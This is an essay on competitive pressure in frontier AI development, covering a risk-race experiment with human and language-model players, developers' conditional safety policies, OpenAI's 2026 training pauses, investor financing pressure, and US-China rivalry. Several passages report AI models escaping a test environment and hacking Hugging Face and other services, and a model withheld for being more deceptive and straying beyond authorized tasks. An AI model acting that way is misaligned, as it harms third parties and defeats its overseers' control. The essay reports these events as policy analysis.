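The players responded far less to the risk than Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts. In the model's standard setting, almost everyone plays unsafe when the risk is 10 or 60 per cent, and almost no one does when it is 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume a good deal of random behaviour to match the real players.

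Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. A player's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. The 10 per cent group chose unsafe more often, but it was added later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, against 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits and leave out the first round.

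The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same more than doubled, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent.

The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han estimate that when both players had just played safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn an even chance into 57 per cent. A one-step gap is fairly large in this race, since it takes two rounds in which only the rival plays unsafe. The effect is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) if the regression includes the player's first move, and is not significant (*p* = 0.11) if it does not. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates show leaders slightly more likely than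 trailing players to do so again. In the simpler regressions, which average over these situations, trailing players were no more likely than leading ones to choose unsafe.

Both patterns come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment did not measure how often people would choose the unsafe option without one. A setback hurt only the winner, which made staying behind the surest way to avoid a loss. Staying behind offers no protection in the models where a catastrophe hits every developer.

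### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race in August 2026 with language models as players. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so the paper extends their work and is not an independent check. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played against copies of themselves.

Over the first five rounds, the human players chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, but its sequences of moves looked different. Most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while the people varied widely.

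The models responded differently to being behind. Pham and colleagues ran races of three to five players with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 per cent of the time in any position. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as run by someone with a strong appetite for risk, the model chose the unsafe move more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). A likely reason is that unsafe moves put a player in the lead, so the leaders are disproportionately players who were already taking risks. In the human data too, a player's position partly reflects the risks they have already taken.

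It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Changing the appetite for risk described in the prompt from lowest to highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make competitive decisions, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt will probably affect those decisions a great deal. The results are not evidence about how the companies themselves behave.

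### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies seldom explain their competitive decisions, but two leading developers have written down how they might respond to a careless rival. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is the company's policy for models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI writes that if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

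OpenAI attached three conditions to such a change. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's while sharing information to show that they are. OpenAI says the third condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, used looser wording: "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out that line.

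The clause resembles the conditional strategy in Han and colleagues' model, except that OpenAI promises not to go as far as its rival. If only two developers had such a clause, the one that relaxed its safeguards would still be the more careful of the two, so the other would have no new excuse to relax its own. But every developer with the clause could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the industry. The risk condition is a weak defence against this, because each developer can truthfully find that its own change adds little to the existing danger, even if all their changes together add a lot.

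The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. By October 2024 the policy had a clause, much like OpenAI's, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In that case it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

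In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause even if other companies did not. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes Anthropic's own delays depend partly on whether it has a significant lead. If a company expects to break an unconditional promise, withdrawing it is more honest, but rivals then have less reason to expect restraint from that company.

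If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI self-improvement, OpenAI's framework also requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The clause about rivals covers Critical systems too, so OpenAI could in principle relax this rule if a competitor were careless. In May 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later it was preparing to rewrite the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The rule on halting development had become relevant by then.

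### Anthropic's reason for joining the race

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has long had to explain why it builds a technology it considers dangerous. It argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, so developers that focus on safety should be at the front instead of leaving that place to others. Anthropic repeated this argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it called the strategy a bet and conceded that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

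The argument requires both that somebody will build powerful AI and that Anthropic's presence reduces the danger by more than its competition increases it. Anthropic might reduce the danger by studying the most capable models first-hand, by winning customers from less careful companies, or by setting an example that rivals follow. There is some evidence that developers copy one another's precautions. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that a framework from Meta partly informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

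Critics reply that a careful developer is still one more competitor. Rivals respond to its products whatever its intentions, and in most of the formal models an extra competitor makes everyone hurry. Developers can also all believe at once that they are more careful than the rest, and so all use the same argument. If they all act on it, powerful AI arrives sooner, partly because each assumed it was coming anyway. A company whose influence depends on being at the front also always has a reason not to stop.

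The strength of this reply depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already building advanced AI in 2021, so it was reasonable to assume that others would go ahead, but it is much less clear that they would have gone as fast. Anthropic can hold this position and still support a joint stop. On 4 June 2026 it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

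### When OpenAI stopped

The same Axios article describes a petition by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Yet Altman was already saying that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

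In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) on its latest models intended for release.

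On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

The halt was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and many Astra workloads remained paused. Smaller training runs continued, as did some work on Astra that met the new security requirements. Forlini says other research and work on customer products also continued. She describes the halt as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

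OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, as it later disclosed. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

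OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished product, because of its own test results. In that respect the shelving is more telling than the company's response to the July breach. After the breach, OpenAI faced angry victims, public scrutiny and research systems it could not trust, so carrying on as before would have hurt it whatever its rivals did. But an unreliable model can also drive away customers, and a company may withhold one for that reason alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is ahead slows down even if its rival does not, provided the danger to its own profits is high enough. OpenAI's decisions fit that description at least as well as they fit a sacrifice for the public.

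### What the stops cost, and whether rivals used the time

OpenAI reported that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. Some of the cost is permanent, because automated systems now monitor the company's models during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run those models. Forlini cites outside experts who put the computing bill for investigating the July breach at between $4 million and $15 million. None of these figures measures how far a company falls behind its competitors when it pauses, which is the main disadvantage of pausing in a race.

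OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost", again without giving a number. It was arguing at the time for shared standards that would keep more cautious developers from falling behind, so it had a reason to emphasize the loss. Its release record suggests that the pause delayed it by weeks and that it kept its competitive position. GPT-6.2 Astra was out in November, the month after the planned release of the model OpenAI had shelved.

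Rivals kept working during OpenAI's pauses, but they had probably begun developing the models they released in October and November well before then, so the releases do not show that anyone sped up to take advantage of the pauses. Anthropic also delayed training its next flagship model, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to overtake a competitor that had stopped.

In November OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". The players in the experiment saw their rival's last move after every round, but a developer that pauses may have to wait months, until the next models come out, to learn whether its rivals slowed down too. In the meantime it has to justify the delay to its funders.

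## How investors make stopping costly

Funders mind a delay because they put up money expecting growth. Computing power is developers' largest expense. It accounted for $18.8 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Developers pay for it with outside money, under long contracts, or both.

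Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When demand exceeded that capacity in the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5 billion of computing power at short notice and at a much higher price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives this purchase as one of two main reasons for the quarter's operating loss of $567 million, which followed a profit of $974 million the quarter before. A developer that avoids long contracts is freer to stop, but it pays more for chips and may not get them at all.

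By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It cannot cancel several of its largest contracts, so it must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Some of the money goes to rival developers, including SpaceXAI, which Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

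Investors pay for growth that has not happened yet. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options, or roughly 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Estimates were $2 trillion in mid-August, before quarterly growth slowed from 145 to 45 per cent, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

New models supply much of the growth. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The figure probably overstates what a pause would cost, because many customers move to the newest Claude just because it is available and would have kept paying for the old one. But they could move to a rival's newer model instead, and many have no long-term contract.

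### How long a pause can last

A hypothetical developer earns $3 billion a month, spends $3.5 billion a month on fixed computing bills and $1 billion a month on other costs, and has $30 billion in cash. If its revenue grows by 10 per cent a month, it breaks even in the fifth month, after using less than $3 billion of its cash. This ignores the extra computing power that growth would require. Now suppose it stops training new models, keeps selling the old ones and cannot raise more money.

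| What happens during the pause | Full months the cash lasts |
|---|---|
| Revenue stays level | 20 |
| Revenue falls 5% a month | 12 |
| Revenue falls 10% a month | 10 |
| Revenue falls 5% a month and lenders require a $10 billion reserve | 9 |
| Revenue falls 5% a month but the developer can cancel half its computing bills | 26 |

The contracts matter more here than how fast customers leave. The developer would also be in difficulty well before its cash ran out. If its revenue fell by 5 per cent a month, it would be down 46 per cent after a year, and the developer would have to raise money as a shrinking company. It could probably still sell shares, but at a lower price, so its existing investors would own less of the company. They therefore have reason to oppose even a pause that the developer would survive.

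Anthropic has far more room than this. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of its commitments were due over the following 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share offering and a private sale of shares to six technology companies should bring in about $105 billion more. Together, its existing funds and the new money would cover those commitments three times over even if Anthropic earned nothing, so a shortage of cash would not prevent it from pausing for several months.

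A pause of several years would be harder for Anthropic to afford. About $447.5 billion of its commitments fall due before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile. After the first 12 months, that works out at roughly $9.7 billion a month, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $5.7 billion a month. The company can comfortably afford the contracts it has signed only if it keeps growing. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

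A developer that stops training can put its chips to other uses. Anthropic was short of capacity for paying customers, so it could have used some of its training chips to serve them. A developer can also rent out spare chips, as SpaceXAI does. That would make a pause cheaper, but if the tenant is a rival that trains on them, the industry as a whole may not slow down.

### Why investors do not hold back either

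An investor who declines to fund AI development because its pace worries them will miss the gains if AI companies prosper, while competing funds collect them. If the companies collapse, the funds that bought their shares all lose together, and clients have less reason to blame any one manager. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that failing in a conventional way is better for a professional's reputation than succeeding in an unconventional one. In 2026, AI shares accounted for nearly three quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A manager who avoided those shares probably trailed the index.

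Refusing to invest also does little to restrain a popular company. Anthropic increased its offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and still sold them at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed. An investor who stayed away on principle would have left more shares for someone else. Index funds cannot refuse, because they must buy whatever the index includes. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal.

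Some investors profit directly from AI development. The six companies in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing power. In a pause, they could lose orders and the value of their shares could fall. Without such sales, an investor with stakes in several developers might favour a joint slowdown, because it gains nothing when one of its companies takes customers from another. Alphabet's position is more complicated because it owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it through Google DeepMind.

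The large technology companies make the same calculation with their own money. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists their planned capital spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and equipment. For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 by Tom's Hardware's count.

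Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts on an earnings call in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Alphabet could find other uses for any infrastructure it did not need for AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk.

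Both men were defending spending they had already chosen, and they were comparing risks to their own companies, not to the public. Fear of rivals is also not the only explanation for the spending, since Anthropic's shortage of capacity shows that at least some of the demand is real.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, investors in OpenAI had almost no formal power over it. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

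On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for his return. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Many of these employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a purchase of staff shares that Thrive had been preparing to lead, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

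Sam Altman returned to OpenAI within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff stay, and Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ them. Investors could therefore help reverse the decision even though they had no vote on the board.

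The episode is weaker evidence about how employees would react if a board slowed development. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave staff little explanation, and many employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or fear for the company, rather than to protect their shares. A board that paused training for a stated reason might keep its employees' support. When OpenAI's own management ordered pauses in 2026, no comparable revolt followed.

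### Two decisions about going public

In September 2026, on the day of Amodei's call for pacing, Fortune published an interview in which Altman said it would be "ill-advised" to list OpenAI on the stock market now (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). The decision postponed a listing until at least 2027.

AP linked the delay to OpenAI's safety efforts, while Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received other listings first. Both may be true. As a private company, OpenAI does not have to defend a delayed model to the public markets every quarter, but it still needs outside money for computing power. The Greek site Reporter.gr, drawing on Reuters, observes that each new capability can help to justify the next funding round. OpenAI gave up one source of money while it still had others, so its decision is weak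 evidence about whether it could afford a long pause.

Anthropic went ahead with its share offering. It had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June. In the 11 months to August, it had agreed to $517 billion of computing deals, according to figures from The Information that Randall cites. It made the prospectus public on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November after the offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

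Investors' reaction to the call for pacing is harder to interpret. AI shares around the world fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, and Randall attributes the fall to worries about an industry-wide slowdown. One day's trading is weak evidence, but if Randall is right, investors disliked the prospect of developers stopping together, not only of one stopping alone. An arrangement that binds every developer protects each from its rivals, but it still delays the revenue that shareholders have paid for.

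Two months later, investors paid more than Anthropic had first asked. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Amodei had supported pacing throughout, and Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors.

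Investors may have been willing to pay for caution, or they may have expected it to cost little. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, took the second view in September, saying that investors would worry if the companies gave up going public, buying computing power and training models, but that the companies were not proposing to do so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not pace its development on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators.

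Amodei's statement on the day of the listing went further. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but investors will test it only when keeping it makes Anthropic's quarterly results visibly worse.

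### What directors may lawfully do

Executives seldom have a legal duty to shareholders to keep developing AI, though they sometimes say they owe it to them. Anthropic's executives are the least likely to have such a duty, because the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. In Anthropic's charter, that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

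Under the Delaware statute, directors meet their duties in striking this balance if their decision is informed, they have no personal stake in it, and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. A board that studied the risks and paused training for six months would very probably meet this standard, and it would not have to show that the pause made shareholders richer.

The same latitude protects a board that decides to race, as long as it has weighed the other interests. People the company harms cannot sue to enforce that requirement. Only stockholders can, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The form therefore allows a board to show restraint but does little to require it.

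OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule. When the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that its directors would consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. If a pause is a question of safety, the directors cannot reject it on the grounds that it would cost investors money.

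Directors of ordinary companies also have more freedom to delay than their duty to shareholders suggests. American courts generally do not second-guess an informed decision that directors make in good faith and without a conflict of interest, and a board can defend a delay as protecting the company's long-term value. Its decision is harder to defend if it openly gives up shareholder value for another cause, as a Delaware court held in 2010 in a case about the classified advertising site Craigslist. The law can also push directors towards caution. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, for failing to set up any system for overseeing food safety.

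Directors who pause may still lose their jobs if shareholders can vote them out. Public shareholders cannot do this at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors who dislike a pause can sell their shares or decline to buy more, which would make new capital more expensive but would not remove the directors.

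### When investors reward caution

A disaster can destroy a company, so shareholders have a financial reason to want safe products. Suppose a pause would lower a company's value by 5 per cent. Shareholders would still gain if the pause cut the risk of such a disaster by more than about five percentage points. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, each percentage point of risk removed is worth $15 billion, so even expensive precautions can pay for themselves.

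Customers may reward caution too. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, so a reputation for caution is at least compatible with rapid growth. Caution may not have caused that growth, since customers may simply have liked the models.

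A careful AI developer keeps only part of the benefit. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any leading developer's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. If Anthropic paused, its shareholders would pay for it themselves, while rivals would share in the protection and could still cause such an incident.

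Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1.5 trillion and the public would bear most of the rest. Insurers could in principle correct this by charging reckless developers more. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

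Financial incentives stop working when the risk is that AI kills everyone. Mowshowitz remarks that in that case, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor choosing between them, or between Anthropic and a rival, can therefore ignore that possibility. Investors have more reason to price in a failure that they would survive and that would ruin only one company.

Investors have not insisted on knowing how much Anthropic spends to prevent either kind of disaster. The draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed called safety work resource-intensive but didn't say how much it cost, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic separately disclosed that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. That figure leaves out safety work that needs little computing power, and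 a single week may not be typical.

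## Why governments press on, and how companies and governments cite each other

Governments can change the laws that investors and directors work within. A government could order every developer on its territory to slow down at the same time, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival. Officials who reject this idea usually argue that developers in other countries would continue.

### The security dilemma

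Scholars of international relations call this predicament a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. One state takes a step to make itself safer, another sees the step as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. This can happen even when neither state wants a conflict, because each is unsure what the other intends.

A security dilemma resembles an assurance game in which the players' precautions reduce their trust in each other. Suppose two governments would both prefer joint restraint but regard falling behind as a disaster. As in the harsher version of the assurance game, each will hold back only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that the other will too. Both start at 85 per cent. One then restricts chip exports, purely as insurance. If this lowers the other's confidence to 80 per cent, the other begins to race, and the first has to race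 too. Each can now cite the other's behaviour as evidence that its own suspicion was justified.

The dilemma is most severe when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. AI models that find flaws in software clearly meet the first condition, because their owner can use them to repair its own systems or to break into someone else's. It is less clear that they favour the attacker, since a defender with the same model can search its own code first.

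In an article published on 13 September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to attack computer systems, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The models' existence worried him, although he did not allege that anyone had used either one against China.

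### What the two governments said in September 2026

On 8 September the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training their own models on those models' answers. The agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*. The next day China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said it would retaliate if Washington used the charge to pressure Chinese companies. The ministry also said it was ready for the AI talks that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

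Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He argued that the United States could safely slow down only by as much as its lead over China. He asked the government to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and by cracking down on smuggling and unauthorized distillation. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The newspaper, quoted in Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, said Amodei wanted to throttle China's progress before negotiating a slowdown.

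On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, about the essay. He answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest, according to Xinhua's English-language report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo did not comment directly on the proposal to slow down, so he did not reject it. OhmyNews concludes that Beijing objected less to a limit on the pace of AI development than to an American company writing it.

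The chip controls in Amodei's plan would widen the American lead and so give American developers more time to be careful. But as in a security dilemma, they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that the talk of safety is a way of holding China back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power, WYSO reports. Without the controls, though, the American lead would be small, and American developers would have little room to slow down alone.

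President Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", and a day later he called the warnings a hoax, as The Straits Times reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. If China verifiably slowed down, the fear of losing the lead would fade, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would still have no reason to slow down.

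Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, gave an answer closer to the textbook dilemma. He accepted that AI needed some safety measures so that it "doesn't run away", but said that losing the American advantage would itself threaten national security. Trump also accepted some oversight on 29 September, when he signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies.

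Chen's article was also about safety, but his fears differed from Amodei's. He put threats to the Communist Party's rule first, such as faked videos and rumours spread by "hostile forces". He also called for tighter party control over AI, partly so that China could compete militarily with countries such as the United States, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Infobae that Beijing viewed AI safety in terms of rivalry.

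This difference matters because the formal models of shared catastrophe assume that an accident anywhere hurts everyone. Building better AI looks like protection to a government that mainly fears AI in foreign hands, but if the government fears that developers will lose control of their systems, building faster makes the danger worse. Two governments that both talk about AI risk may therefore draw opposite conclusions about how fast to build.

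### How the China argument travels between companies and governments

Companies tell governments that strict rules would let China win, and governments turn the argument into policy. Companies can then cite that policy as a reason they cannot stop. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

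The most direct evidence of lobbying comes from fights over particular rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

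OpenAI made similar arguments when the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. Transformer reports that the company mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and invoked it in every policy proposal, including proposals for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules on training data. In its own submission, Google likewise described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The government opened its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. In the plan, it called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state laws.

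In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that spends on elections and has raised over $100 million. One of its stated aims is to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

It is harder to show that this lobbying caused the policy. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China even though this cost Nvidia sales. Officials also had their own reasons to worry about China, beginning with the 2017 plan. Transformer also has a stake in the debate, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for work on AI risk and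 has close links with Anthropic.

The same premise can also support opposite policies. Anthropic wants to win the race by denying China advanced chips, while Nvidia wants to win it by selling American technology to the world. David Sacks has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to develop its own. The premise therefore gives officials little guidance on what to do, but it makes doing less look patriotic.

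Companies, in turn, cite government policy to explain their own conduct. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, one reason it gave was that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Most developers point to China or to their rivals instead, so there is less evidence of companies citing government policy than of companies lobbying governments.

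By September 2026, the argument against slowing AI development no longer depended on the companies' support. When several of their leaders asked for a slower pace, Trump replied with the same argument their industry had made for years. Sacks dared the companies to slow down first, and Amodei asked governments to act too, so each side could say the other had to act.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, blames people who warn about catastrophe as well as those who lobby against rules. It argues that describing AI as all-powerful feeds the idea of an arms race in which China must not get the technology, and that developers give governments an excuse for inaction when they call human-level AI inevitable. But a warning can have this effect and still be correct, so the criticism is more about how people present the risk than about how large the risk is.

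### Whether race talk can create a race

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. The description makes caution look like defeat and foreign colleagues look like opponents. It may also persuade another country that a race has begun, and that country's response then starts one.

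The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead can speed up a race. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly expanded its arsenal. The United States had in fact been ahead, and the Soviet Union later built many more missiles.

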